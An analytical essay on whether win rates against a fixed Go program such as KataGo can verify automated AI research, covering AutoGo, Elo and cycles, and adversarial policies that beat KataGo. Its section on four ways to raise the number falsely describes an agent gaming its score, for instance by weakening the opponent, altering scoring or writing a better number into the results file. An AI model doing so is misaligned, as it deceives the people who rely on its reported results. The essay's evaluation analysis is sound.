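# Are win rates against fixed reference opponents really hard to game?

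## What is claimed about win rates as a check on automated research?

AutoGo is an open-source project from 2026 in which AI agents do much of the research behind a program that plays the board game Go. Eric Jang, who previously worked on robotics at Google DeepMind and 1X Technologies, offers the code mainly for studying "how to automate the AI researcher driving the project".

An automated research loop is an AI agent that repeatedly changes code or training, measures the result and keeps what scores better. Willison, a software developer and blogger, describes one in which a programmer gave Anthropic's model Claude a paper on running language models too large for a computer's memory, and Claude ran 90 experiments to find the most efficient code. Efficiency is a convenient score because a clock can measure it, but much research has no measure that convenient, and a loop with a poorly chosen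 score will accumulate changes that raise the score and achieve nothing else. One proposal is to have the loop build a game-playing program and to score that program by its win rate, the share of games it wins against a stated opponent under stated conditions. The opponent would be a reference opponent, a player (usually a program) that the researchers keep unchanged so that they can score many candidates against it.

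In AutoGo, the human researcher asks Claude for experiments and comments on the results. The agent has a standing instruction for pushing a single metric as far as it can, and another for running a one-off experiment. Jang's examples of metrics are the network's error on positions held back from training and the number of moves the system can generate per second. Jang and his agents ran more than 200 experiments in about four months. Some experiments in January 2026 tuned the program's search settings by win rate, but the targets Jang recommends for the agents are more modest, and the match against a strong opponent was a check on the resulting program. AutoGo is therefore a weak test of what an agent does when its whole task is to raise a win rate.

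### The 77% result

The reference opponent was KataGo, a leading open-source Go program by David Wu, in the release kata1-zhizi-b40c768nbt-fdx6c. In an evaluation dated April 6, 2026, AutoGo won 80 of 104 games (77%) on the full 19×19 board, with 42 wins in 55 games as Black and 38 in 49 as White. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between about 68% and 84%. The similar win rates for the two colours are mildly reassuring, because Black moves first and a mistake in compensating White for this would tend to make the results lopsided.

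Jang does not say how many visits either program used, which makes the figure hard to interpret. Visits are the positions that a Go program examines by search before each move.

In Go two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid. They capture stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. With 361 possible first moves and games of 250 to 300 moves, no computer can try every continuation. Programs cope by combining a neural network with a search. As Wu explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, the network takes in a position and puts out two guesses, one about which moves are plausible and one about how likely each player is to win. The search then looks ahead under the guidance of those guesses. Each step of it, called a simulation, starts at the current position and walks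 forward, choosing at every turn the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N_a)

Here Q(a) is the average winning chance the search has found so far after move *a*, P(a) is the network's initial preference for the move, N counts the simulations that have passed through the position, N_a counts those that tried *a*, and c is a constant. The left-hand term favours moves that have turned out well, while the other favours moves with a high initial preference that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program averages the network's estimate of who will win there into all the positions on the path back. After the last simulation, it plays the move it tried most often.

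More visits make play much stronger. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website of a research project on beating KataGo, an earlier KataGo network without search plays like one of the top 100 European professionals, and the same network with 4,096 visits is superhuman. A 77% win rate, respectable against the network without search, would be far more impressive against it with 4,096 visits. Jang also does not state AutoGo's own visits, the scoring rules or the points of compensation for White, which a full report of the match would include.

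He also does not say whether the winning network had learned from KataGo's games. The public AutoGo site describes the network as "trained from self-play", which means training a player on games against itself or its earlier versions. Self-play works in Go because search improves on the network's first guess. The program searches before every move, and its trainers then adjust the network to predict what the search concluded and who won the game, so that the next round of search starts from a better guess. But self-play need not start with an untrained network. Jang advises people to begin with human games, or with games that an existing program has played against itself, and to let the network improve from there. Several of his experiments in January 2026 trained networks on KataGo data. In a comparison of computing costs, he marks KataGo, but not AutoGo, as having learned from random play.

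Jang provisionally estimates that AutoGo took 3,000 hours of GPU time, compared with 12,000 for KataGo. If AutoGo's network learned from KataGo's games, then AutoGo also relied on part of KataGo's 12,000 hours, and the real saving is smaller than the 9,000-hour difference.

### The case for a Go match as the final test

Jang made his argument in a May 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Eric Jang*). He distinguishes two loops. The inner loop is the research itself: writing code, training models, running experiments, and guessing whether an idea will work. The outer loop is checking whether the result does what its makers think it does, and a test that can check this is an outer-loop verifier. Jang argues that Go research exercises many of the skills that other AI research requires, but that its product is "very quick to verify" because anyone can check who won a game. He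 suggests that a hard game that "cannot be cheated easily" could serve as the outer-loop signal even for a discovery as large as the principles of deep learning.

Patel proposed the specific test, a win rate against KataGo. Jang replied, "That's one of them," and went on to others that interested him more. An agent might have to predict its program's win rate before training it, or predict how performance will grow with computing power, and real games would be used to check the prediction. An agent scored on its forecasts has less reason to inflate the win rate, though it could still do well by building dull, predictable players. The claim Jang volunteered is therefore about games as verifiers in general. He agreed only in passing to the narrower proposal of a win rate against one fixed program, which is easier to attack.

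There is still a good case for using win rates as a check, because the rules of the game determine who won. Computer Go generally uses the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which a player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the empty points in regions that touch no enemy stone. A few lines of code can compute this score. This avoids a problem with having a human or a language model grade research papers, which is that a fluent paper may get a better grade than it deserves.

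The opponent also responds to the candidate's moves, whereas an ordinary benchmark is a fixed list of questions, and a system can do well on it by having seen the answers. In Go, after a few dozen moves the two programs are usually in a position that neither has met before, so the candidate has to keep finding good moves for the rest of the game. Games also take little compute, so a researcher who doubts a result can run another thousand.

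Programmers worked on Go for decades without reaching the level of the best humans, and the programs that finally did relied on deep learning. Jang infers that anyone trying to build a very strong Go program would probably have had to discover deep learning on the way. If a target has no shortcuts, anyone who reaches it must have done the research it requires. I think the argument depends on Go having no shortcuts, but that premise holds for playing Go well against any opponent.

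 Beating one unchanging program is a different task, and may be a much easier one.

Jang himself gives the reason, which is that a strategy targeting a player's known bias can do better against that player than perfect play would. Both players in Go can see the whole board, so a perfect strategy exists that no opponent can beat on average. If KataGo played perfectly, it would have no bias to target, and a high win rate against it would be impossible. But KataGo does not play perfectly. Even at 4,096 visits, one program built to beat it won 97.3% of their games.

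### What a win rate may show

If a loop reports a win rate of 77%, the plainest reading is that the candidate beat this opponent in 77% of games under the conditions tested. For AutoGo, the number of games supports that reading, apart from the gaps in the conditions already described.

Usually people want to conclude more, namely that playing strength rose. Playing strength is how well a player does against a broad range of opponents, and the common way to put a number on it is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. The difference *d* between two players' ratings gives the expected score of the higher-rated one:

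E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 50%, and a score of 77% corresponds to a lead of about 210 points. The formula assumes that a single number per player is enough to predict the result of every pairing. Yamashita (2021), in *CGOS source on github*, a discussion among developers of Go programs, gives an example from shogi, or Japanese chess, where that assumption is doubtful. Ichiyo Shimizu, then the highest-rated woman professional on his list, had a rating of 1578, which fell to 1286 when he left out her games against other women. The two groups seldom met, so the ratings depended heavily on who had played whom. Yamashita suspects the same problem among Go programs of different generations. A rating from games against KataGo alone is an extreme case, since it is based on one pairing and any prediction about other opponents is extrapolation.

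AutoGo gives some reason for caution about win rates. Jang writes that his best model "plays OK" but misjudges life and death, meaning whether a group of stones can escape capture. He blames the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count doomed stones until they are captured, whereas human players agree to remove them. The model he describes may not be the one that played in April. Still, life and death is central to Go, and a program that is weak at it could score well against an opponent that seldom tests that skill.

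The most ambitious reading is that the research was good, meaning that the loop found a method that works for the reasons given and would work again elsewhere. Jang hopes for this when he speaks of carrying skills over from Go to robotics or biology, but Patel doubted that a win rate could identify such research. A player's strength is poor evidence of good research, because a loop may find a valuable training method but test it on a network too small to win, or produce a very strong player by using ten times the computing power with an old method.

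### Four ways to raise the number falsely

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that when people optimise a measure, it tends to stop tracking what they chose it to measure. A common form in machine learning is reward hacking, or scoring well on a measure without achieving what its designers intended. Neither requires bad intent. A loop that keeps any change that scores better will keep false improvements as readily as true ones, and a win rate allows at least four kinds of false improvement.

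An automated research loop can exploit the reference opponent, which means beating it through a specific weakness in a way that does not reflect playing strength. The wins are real, so inspecting the scores will not reveal the problem. Jang describes a training method for games such as StarCraft that comes close to doing this deliberately. The learner plays one fixed opponent, receives a reward of one for a win and zero otherwise, and trains until it wins. The result approaches a best response, the strategy that scores highest against that opponent. In the systems he has in mind, the trainers repeat this against many opponents and combine the results into one player, whereas a loop with a single reference opponent learns only to beat that opponent.

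The agent can also tamper with the match. It might cut KataGo's visits, change how the program scores a finished game, count the opponent's crashes as wins, or write a better number into the results file. The win rate is then false even on its plainest reading. The rules of Go are fixed, but the software that applies them is ordinary code, and in AutoGo the agent that edits the training code can also run the evaluations. Accidental bugs can make the win rate false too. Jang mentions a recent bug in his own code in the kind of position where human and Tromp-Taylor scoring differ, and he often had to track down infrastructure faults by asking Claude the right question. A scorer that favours the candidate by accident does the same damage as one altered on purpose, and the research loop will build on its results.

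A third possibility is to bypass the intended method. An agent told to develop a new way of learning Go from scratch could download KataGo's network and submit a lightly altered copy, consult KataGo during the game, or train on KataGo's games. The resulting player may be superb and would beat other opponents too, since only the claim about the research is false. A larger and more varied set of opponents, an obvious remedy for exploits, would therefore not detect the problem. Whether a step counts as cheating also depends on the instructions. Training on KataGo's games is sensible if the aim is a strong program, but it ruins an experiment meant to show how much a program can discover alone.

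Finally, the loop can select lucky results. In Jang's example, one of two evenly matched players wins 51 of 100 games by chance, and a naive learner then imitates the winner's every move. The effect grows with the number of attempts. If 200 candidates, each exactly as strong as the reference opponent, play 104 games each, the luckiest will typically score about 63%. That is well short of 77%, so this kind of luck could not by itself have lifted a program of KataGo's strength to AutoGo's result. The danger is greater for the small improvements that a research loop depends on. If a change raises the true win rate from 50% to 52%, it takes about 2,500 games for the gain to reach two standard errors, so a loop that decides after a hundred games will mostly keep noise.

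## Does beating one opponent show that a player is stronger?

Researchers can misjudge playing strength from a win rate even when it is free of tampering and luck, because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Game theorists call this non-transitivity. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors.

One Go program rarely beats another every time, so in a more realistic cycle, A might beat B in 70% of games, B beat C in 70%, and C beat A in 70%.

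| | against A | against B | against C | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

A researcher who uses B as the reference opponent will see A score 70% and C score 30%, and will keep A and discard C. Yet C beats A in 70% of their games, and all three have the same average score. The 40-point gap between A and C comes entirely from the choice of B as the reference. B would look best if C were the reference, and C would look best if A were. Replacing the reference with each new winner doesn't help either. The researcher would move from B to A, from A to C and from C back to B, recording three wins at 70% and ending with the original program.

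### Best responses and exploitability

The table is a payoff matrix. Write P_ij for the share of games that player *i* wins against player *j*, and subtract one half, so that an even match counts as zero:

M_ij = P_ij − 1/2

One player's gain is then the other's loss, or M_ij = −M_ji. The best response to *j* is the player with the highest entry in *j*'s column:

BR(j) = argmax_i M_ij

Here the best response to B is A. For a research loop, the list of rows contains every program it could write.

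A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a choice of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. No single program in the cycle will do, since an opponent who knows which one is coming can send in its best response. The equilibrium has to be a mixture, in which a player picks program *i* with probability p_i before each game and at least breaks even against every opponent:

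Σ_i p_i M_ij ≥ 0 for every j

In the example these inequalities force the three probabilities to be equal, so the equilibrium plays each program a third of the time. (Perfect play in Go needs no mixing, but a set of imperfect programs can still form a cycle.)

Exploitability is how much a best response gains against a player beyond the value of the game under perfect play. That value is zero here, so for a mixture *p*

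exploitability(p) = max_i Σ_j M_ij p_j

Each of A, B and C has an exploitability of 0.2, or 20 percentage points above an even score, and the equal mixture has an exploitability of zero. Switching from B to A raises the win rate against B from 50% to 70% but leaves exploitability unchanged.

A win rate against a reference holds the opponent fixed, whereas exploitability depends on the opponent that does best against the player, which researchers first have to find. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) approximated that opponent for xiangqi (Chinese chess) in *JiangJun* by training an attacker with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method of self-play guided by search. The attacker won 25.53% of games against a standard AlphaZero program and 8.41% against their own program, which they had designed to cope with cycles. Such figures are lower bounds, because a better attacker might win more.

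### How much of a win is strength?

Real games are neither pure rock-paper-scissors nor a perfect ladder. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, describe a way to separate the two ingredients. It starts by turning each win rate into log-odds:

L_ij = ln(P_ij / P_ji)

An even match gives 0, a 70% win rate gives 0.85 and a 30% win rate gives −0.85. The reason for using log-odds is that in the Elo formula they are proportional to the difference between two ratings. The next step is to average each player's row over all *n* players:

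r_i = (1/n) Σ_j L_ij

These averages are the transitive part of the game, and on their own they would predict log-odds of r_i − r_j for each pairing. Whatever they fail to predict is the cyclic part:

C_ij = L_ij − (r_i − r_j)

In the example, A's row is 0, 0.85 and −0.85, which averages to zero. The rows of B and C also average to zero, so the transitive part is zero everywhere and the whole matrix is cyclic. A's 70% win rate against B therefore reflects no difference in general strength.

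Now suppose that the researchers do improve A, adding 0.40 to its log-odds against both of the others. A beats B in 78% of games and scores 39% against C. The row averages become 0.27 for A and −0.13 for each of the others. The difference between them equals the improvement of 0.40, and the cyclic remainder is still 0.85. About a third of A's log-odds advantage over B now comes from strength, and the rest comes from a favourable pairing. These proportions can't be worked out from the 78% alone, without games against C.

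*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) extends the split to unlimited sets of players, such as every possible setting of a neural network. In this version, a fixed reference is safe when the game is purely transitive, meaning that the result of *v* against *w* is a difference of ratings, f(v) − f(w). Since f(w) is the same for every *v*, the same player does best against every reference opponent. In a purely cyclic game, a player's results against the whole population sum to zero, so wins against some opponents are offset by losses to others. Most games have both transitive and cyclic parts.

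Even on a perfect ladder, the reference should be strong. Under the Elo formula, a program rated 800 points above its reference wins 99.0% of games and one rated 1,000 points above wins 99.7%, so it takes many games to tell them apart.

The averages also depend on who is in the pool. If eight copies of B are added to the example, making nine in all, A's average against the other players rises to 66% and C's falls to 34%, though neither player has changed. Balduzzi and Tuyls's group warn that copies of a beatable opponent can inflate an Elo rating in the same way. So a pool of a hundred opponents is not broad if ninety of them are successive versions of one program.

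### What an Elo rating leaves out

To represent a cycle, Elo ratings would have to satisfy r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A, which no three numbers can do. As Balduzzi and colleagues showed in 2018, Elo ratings can reproduce a set of win rates exactly only if, for every three players,

L_ij + L_jk + L_ki = 0

In the 70% cycle, the sum is 2.54. If all three players play each other equally often, they end up with equal ratings, and the formula predicts a 50% win rate in each pairing, although the actual split is 70–30.

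The same paper describes a cycle in Go among the commercial program Zen and two partial versions of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One version used a value network, which estimates who will win, and the other used a policy network, which suggests moves. The ratings used for the predictions came from a larger group of eight programs.

| Pairing | Observed | Predicted from Elo |
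|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% |

The ratings predict the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. A researcher who used Zen as the reference opponent would have seen the policy version win every game and the value version win 40%, and would have discarded the value version, even though it beats the policy version in their direct match. These programs were much weaker than a modern KataGo, but they were real Go programs, and nobody had built them to form a cycle.

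Ratings from a single reference opponent are worse than ratings from a round robin. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove that whenever the log-odds don't add up, at least two match schedules give the same players different final ratings. Their proof uses schedules in which exactly one chain of matches connects any two players, as happens when every candidate plays only the reference. The rating gap between two players is then the sum of the gaps along the chain. In the 70% cycle with B as the reference, A ends 147 points above B, and C ends 147 points below B. This puts A 294 points above C, so the Elo formula predicts that A will beat C in 84% of games, but A actually wins only 30%.

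Hamilton and colleagues also prove that any schedule connecting all the players has exactly one set of ratings at which the expected change is zero. The ratings therefore fluctuate around fixed values no matter how cyclic the game is, so their stability is not evidence that they are right.

A fixed reference can put two players in the wrong order even when there is no cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, consider three players, where the first narrowly beats the other two and the second almost always beats the third. Suppose the first wins 55% of games against each opponent, and the second wins 95% against the third. The order is transitive, but the second player averages 70% against the other two and the first only 55%. The second player therefore gets a higher Elo rating than the first in a round robin, and also when both are rated only on their games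 against the third player.

Bertrand and colleagues count this as a failure of Elo, because the ratings predict the wrong winner when the top two meet. Whether it is a failure depends on what the ratings are for. If playing strength means doing well against a broad range of opponents, there is a case for favoring the player who averages 70%. The example does show that the absence of cycles is not enough to make a reference opponent safe. The log-odds must also be additive, so that the size of a win over one opponent predicts the size of a win over another. Rating methods that use more than one number per player can represent some of what Elo misses, but they need results from more than one pairing.

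### The spinning-top hypothesis

How much cycles matter in practice depends on how common they are among the players a researcher would compare. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) hypothesized that the games people play for enjoyment are shaped like a spinning top, where height is the strength of a way of playing and width is the amount of cycling at that strength. The shape would be narrow at the bottom, where players lose to almost everyone, wide in the middle, where many styles counter one another, and narrow again near perfect play.

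The idea that cycles shrink as players improve fits ordinary experience of games. Practice makes people better, and a game in which it didn't would not hold their interest, but intermediate players still lose to some opponents they ought to beat. As they improve, they fix the weaknesses that particular styles exploit. For perfect players the claim follows from logic alone, because a player who never loses on balance cannot belong to a cycle. It is unclear how far below perfection the cycles start to shrink.

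Czarnecki and colleagues proved only that enormous cycles exist. Their theorem covers games in which each player can send the other at least *n* bits through their moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. In any such game, one can choose any pattern of wins and losses among about 2^n strategies and find strategies that produce it.

The proof constructs strategies that collude. Each strategy has a number, which the player encodes in its opening moves. Both players then look up the pair of numbers in a table agreed in advance, and the one listed as the loser loses on purpose. In Go, Black and White can each fill their own half of the board, leaving the centre point empty, and encode their numbers in the order they place their 180 stones. Black then resigns if the table lists Black as the loser, and otherwise plays in the centre. There are more than 2^1000 possible orders, so Go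 contains a cycle at least that long. Even in tic-tac-toe, 47 strategies can produce any pattern of results against each other.

Nobody would enter these strategies in a tournament, and Czarnecki and colleagues say that the theorem does not prove the spinning-top shape. In particular, it does not show whether the shape is narrow at the top. To find out, they took measurements in nine games. Eight were small: Go and Quoridor (a race in which players place walls to slow each other), each on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, 3×3 Hex, Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, and a version of tic-tac-toe in which making a line loses. The ninth was the video game StarCraft II, for which they used results among 900 agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar.

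For the small games, they generated about 2,000 players per game from standard search programs. They varied how far each program looked ahead, gave each setting 50 different random seeds, and included programs that tried to lose. Each pair played twice, swapping sides, and players with identical results were dropped. They then measured cycling by what they call Nash clustering. They found the Nash equilibrium of the whole table, removed the players it uses as the first cluster, and repeated this with the rest. On a perfect ladder every cluster has one member, while the 70% cycle forms a single cluster of three. In all nine games the clusters were largest among players of middling strength and got smaller towards the weakest and strongest, although on the 3×3 Go board even the strongest players formed clusters of more than one.

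The result is suggestive, but the sampling may have contributed to it. The random seeds mattered when a search stopped before the end of the game and the program had to guess. Deep searches of tiny games seldom need to guess, so the strongest settings would tend to produce nearly identical players, and a small number of distinct players can form only small clusters. The AlphaStar data has a different problem, because its agents came from a process that trained new agents to beat old ones. Czarnecki and colleagues caution that their results describe those agents and not necessarily StarCraft II.

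They also show that random numbers can produce a spinning top. Each player gets a strength drawn from a bell curve, and each pairing gets a random bonus or penalty. Most players have middling strength, so most cycles occur among them. The bonuses and penalties are just as large among the best players, so the top is narrow only because few players are that strong. Cluster size therefore measures how many sampled players take part in cycles, but a reference opponent's reliability depends on how far one pairing can depart from what strength predicts. If a loop produced many new players near the top of such a game, cycles would appear there too.

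### Cycles in human chess and xiangqi

Programs with a limited search do not play like weak humans, so Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) tested the hypothesis on people in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*. They drew on more than a billion game records from two chess sites, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server, and sampled 120,000 Lichess games from each month. Because two people seldom play each other often enough to give a reliable win rate, they grouped players by rating and treated each group as one player, averaging its results with White and with Black.

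They counted cycles of three as well as forming Nash clusters. These cycles can be counted with a table that has 1 wherever the row player beats the column player and 0 elsewhere. When the table is cubed by matrix multiplication, each diagonal entry is the number of three-step routes that start from that player, go from winner to loser at each step, and return. For A, B and C, each diagonal entry is 1. Both measures peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700 in every year and on both sites, and declined at lower and higher ratings.

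Two features of the method could create some of that bulge. First, when two bands had played no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with the score predicted from Elo ratings, and scores predicted this way cannot form cycles. Gaps are most likely at the extremes, where there are few players, so the method tends to make the extremes look transitive. Second, where bands did play each other, chance can reverse the expected result and add false cycles. A band rated 20 points above another should score about 53%, but over 100 games it will score below half more than a quarter of the time. Each band also pools a great many people, which hides individual styles, so the true amount of cycling could be larger than the measured amount.

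Li and colleagues applied the same procedure to a little over 10,000 xiangqi games from the site PlayOK and again found most cycles among the middle bands, those with average win rates between 40% and 60%. With so few games, the result must depend more on the Elo predictions, so it is weaker support than the chess data.

They also report a cycle among three AlphaZero programs saved at successive points in training, with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63%. (They attribute the last result to the wrong pair of programs, but only one reading makes a cycle.) Each pair played at least 100 games. If the number was close to 100, two equal players could easily produce the 54% result by chance, so the cycle may not be real.

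The best evidence about strong human players comes from Bertrand and colleagues, who compared individuals instead of bands. They fitted a model to 4.7 million Lichess games between players rated above 2400 and opponents rated above 2200. The model gives each player two numbers, so it can represent either a ladder or a cycle. Among pairs who had met more than 80 times, the fit was a pure ladder. Professional StarCraft II was less like a ladder, even among pairs with more than 200 games. The chess result agrees with the hypothesis, but the model captures only the largest pattern in the results, and pairs who play each other 80 times online are not a random sample.

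### What a strong reference can and cannot do

If the top really is narrow, a researcher can reduce the danger by choosing the strongest reference available. If A, B and C are all close to perfect, any of them is unlikely to beat another by 70–30, and a candidate that scores well against B has probably improved in general. This is the most favourable case for a match against KataGo at a high number of visits.

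But the measurements cover search programs that mostly looked for good moves, AlphaStar's agents, and people who wanted to beat whoever they played. A loop rewarded for beating B draws its candidates differently, and they need not come from the narrow part of the spinning top. Czarnecki and colleagues note that a learning algorithm told to beat certain opponents may find very weak strategies that do so, and they argue that cycles may affect algorithms more than they affect people.

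A wider pool of opponents gives only partial protection. As Balduzzi and colleagues pointed out in 2019, someone who has seen only rock and paper will conclude that paper is the better player, and a player who seems dominated may belong to a cycle whose other members are not yet in the pool. A high score against a strong B could come from a candidate near the top or from a mediocre one that happens to counter B. The attacks on KataGo show that a determined search can find a mediocre player that counters a strong one.

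## Can a weak player beat a superhuman Go program?

A weak player can beat a superhuman Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversarial policy, which is a player that learns to beat one fixed opponent (the victim) by finding that opponent's weaknesses. It won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, but lost both of its games against Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go.

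### Adversarial policies before Go

The method comes from simulated robotics. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) froze humanoid robots that another group had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps, then trained new opponents against them for 20 million. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A blocker with ordinary training won 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the sight of it made the runner move badly.

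To check this explanation, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner by feeding it a constant in place of the blocker's position. The blinded runner won 99% of games against the adversarial blocker but only 22% against the ordinary blocker, compared with 53% for the runner that could see. Which runner looks better therefore depends on the blocker. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of these games, so strange behavior alone did not explain the result.

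The attack depends on the victim staying the same. When both players are learning, each one faces a moving target. Once the victim is frozen, its behaviour becomes part of the environment. If T(s, a, v) gives the next state after the adversary does *a* and the victim does *v* in state *s*, the adversary faces

T′(s, a) = T(s, a, v), with v drawn from the victim's fixed behaviour in s

Finding a way to beat a frozen Go program is an ordinary one-player learning problem, so standard reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) can work on it. A reference opponent is frozen too, which makes it useful as a yardstick but also easier to attack.

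These robots were far from superhuman, and they didn't look ahead. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) trained approximate best responses to a copy of AlphaZero, which does look ahead. Wang and colleagues give the win rates in Go as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against it with 800 visits. That copy's strength is hard to judge because the program is private and has no recorded games against people or KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated it by chaining together ratings from other programs, and the results ranged from about 300th in the world to slightly better than the best human, depending on the chain. That left open whether a clearly superhuman program would lose to the same kind of attack.

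### Training a program to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues allowed their adversary only legal moves. They could show KataGo's network any position and read its output, but could not use the numbers inside the network. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has this access, so a research loop that uses KataGo as its reference opponent would have it too.

A high win rate alone would not have shown an exploit, since a program could also beat KataGo by being better at Go. The researchers tracked how much computation the adversary used, to rule out that it won by training or searching for longer than KataGo. They also looked for a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats some third player, and the third player beats the adversary.

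The adversary's training resembles KataGo's self-play, except that the adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo. Its network learns only from positions where the adversary is to move, because learning from KataGo's turns would teach it to imitate KataGo.

The search also had to change. A Go program normally uses its own network to predict both players' moves, which makes sense in self-play but gives the wrong replies when the opponent is a different program. In the adversary's search, each simulation handles the two players differently:

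- On the adversary's turns, it picks a move by the usual search formula, except that the averages and counts leave out unfinished positions where KataGo is to move.
- On KataGo's turns, it draws a move at random from the preferences of KataGo's network.

This search takes little compute, but it models KataGo as a player that never looks ahead. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs KataGo's full search on each of its turns. That version predicts KataGo's moves much better but multiplies the compute by KataGo's visit count, so they used the simpler version for their main results.

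The adversary's network was small and started from random numbers. Each evaluation takes about 1/48 of the arithmetic needed by the largest KataGo network in the study. A random network loses every game to KataGo, which would normally leave it with little to learn from. But the adversary's network, like KataGo's, also learns to predict details such as who will own each point of the board, and it can learn these even from lost games.

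Wang and colleagues also arranged the victims into a curriculum. The KataGo project publishes the networks it saved during training, so the adversary could start against an early one and move to the next when it was winning more than half its games. For their more successful attack, they then raised the visits of the strongest network from 2 to 4 to 8 and eventually to 131,072, requiring a 75% win rate at each step. This curriculum had 28 stages.

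### The passing attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against the strongest KataGo network of the time, which played without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days on V100s, an older Nvidia chip. Wang and colleagues estimate that training KataGo took at least 15,881 GPU-days, so the adversary used at most about 0.13% as many.

The adversary's strategy is to enclose one corner and leave a few stones scattered around the rest of the board, where KataGo is dominant. A human would consider those stones dead and KataGo the clear winner. KataGo then passes, and the adversary ends the game by passing too. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules the scattered stones stay on the board, so the large empty areas around them count for neither player, while the adversary scores its whole corner.

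KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games, and won the three in which it didn't pass. At its last move, its network predicted a win by 135 points on average, although it was one move away from losing by 86.

The wins are valid under the rules of the match, and a research loop's score would include them, whatever the attack shows about KataGo's understanding of Go. A Go player might object that the attack wins only because of how the game is scored, since two humans would agree to remove the doomed stones. But KataGo had trained under a range of rules that included those used in the match, and Wang and colleagues had configured it to play by them and switched off its optional features for human-style play.

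The passing attack is also fragile. The adversary's win rate fell to about 15% when KataGo had only 8 visits, and the adversary could not win when KataGo had 32 or more. Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it had useful moves left, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

Still, a KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training, playing without search, lost every game to a program that played random legal moves. Searching with four visits per move made it much harder to beat. When a match report omits the number of visits, as AutoGo's does, readers cannot tell whether the opponent was vulnerable to such crude attacks.

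### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched KataGo and got a very different adversary, which used 600 visits in all of these matches.

| KataGo's visits | Version of KataGo | Adversary's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Original | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% |
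| 4,096 | Original | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 41 of 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 36 of 50 | 72% |

The matches against the original version matter because a patch can create new weaknesses. Another adversary from the same project beat the patched KataGo by steering it into positions where it should have passed but wasn't allowed to, and that adversary lost to the original. The cyclic attack works on both versions. Only 50 games were played at ten million visits, so the attack's true win rate at that setting could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. Even 58% would be remarkable, because KataGo then needs more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

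Understanding the attack requires knowing how stones are captured in Go. Stones of one colour connected along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. The opponent captures the whole group by filling its last liberty. When a surrounded group is running short of liberties, its owner should connect it to friendly stones or capture some of the stones around it.

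Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, analysed a typical game. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began a small group in one quarter of the board that looked dead by ordinary standards. KataGo surrounded it with stones that joined into a ring. From move 74, the adversary slowly built a second, wider encirclement, which trapped the ring between the adversary's stones inside and outside it.

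This took more than a hundred moves, and until move 189 KataGo could have saved the ring and won easily. Pelrine thinks someone who had played for only a few months might have found a saving move. KataGo played elsewhere and lost the ring. In the sample games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary usually wins by more than 100 points.

During such games, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% and collapses only near the end, often one move before the capture. David Wu suspects that the network miscounts liberties. To assess a group, it must pass information from stone to stone, and in a ring that information may keep circulating without the network detecting that it has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe.

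Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring shape matters by changing one or two stones to break the ring without changing the best move or the fate of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered boards very differently. This confirms that the shape is responsible, but not that double counting is the cause. The adversary also won only on boards of 12×12 or larger, where it managed to set up a ring.

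Search doesn't always correct the mistake, because KataGo uses the same network to judge the positions its search reaches. A line of play that stops short of the capture therefore still looks good. More visits help, though. In ten positions where KataGo had blundered at 1,600 visits against an earlier version of the adversary, it found a winning move in eight of them when given 500,000 visits.

With later training, the adversary partly made up for this by setting deeper traps. Pelrine counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the earliest possible capture of the ring. The average was 6.4 when KataGo played at low visits and 8.4 when it played at ten million. In five positions from games that KataGo lost at one million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

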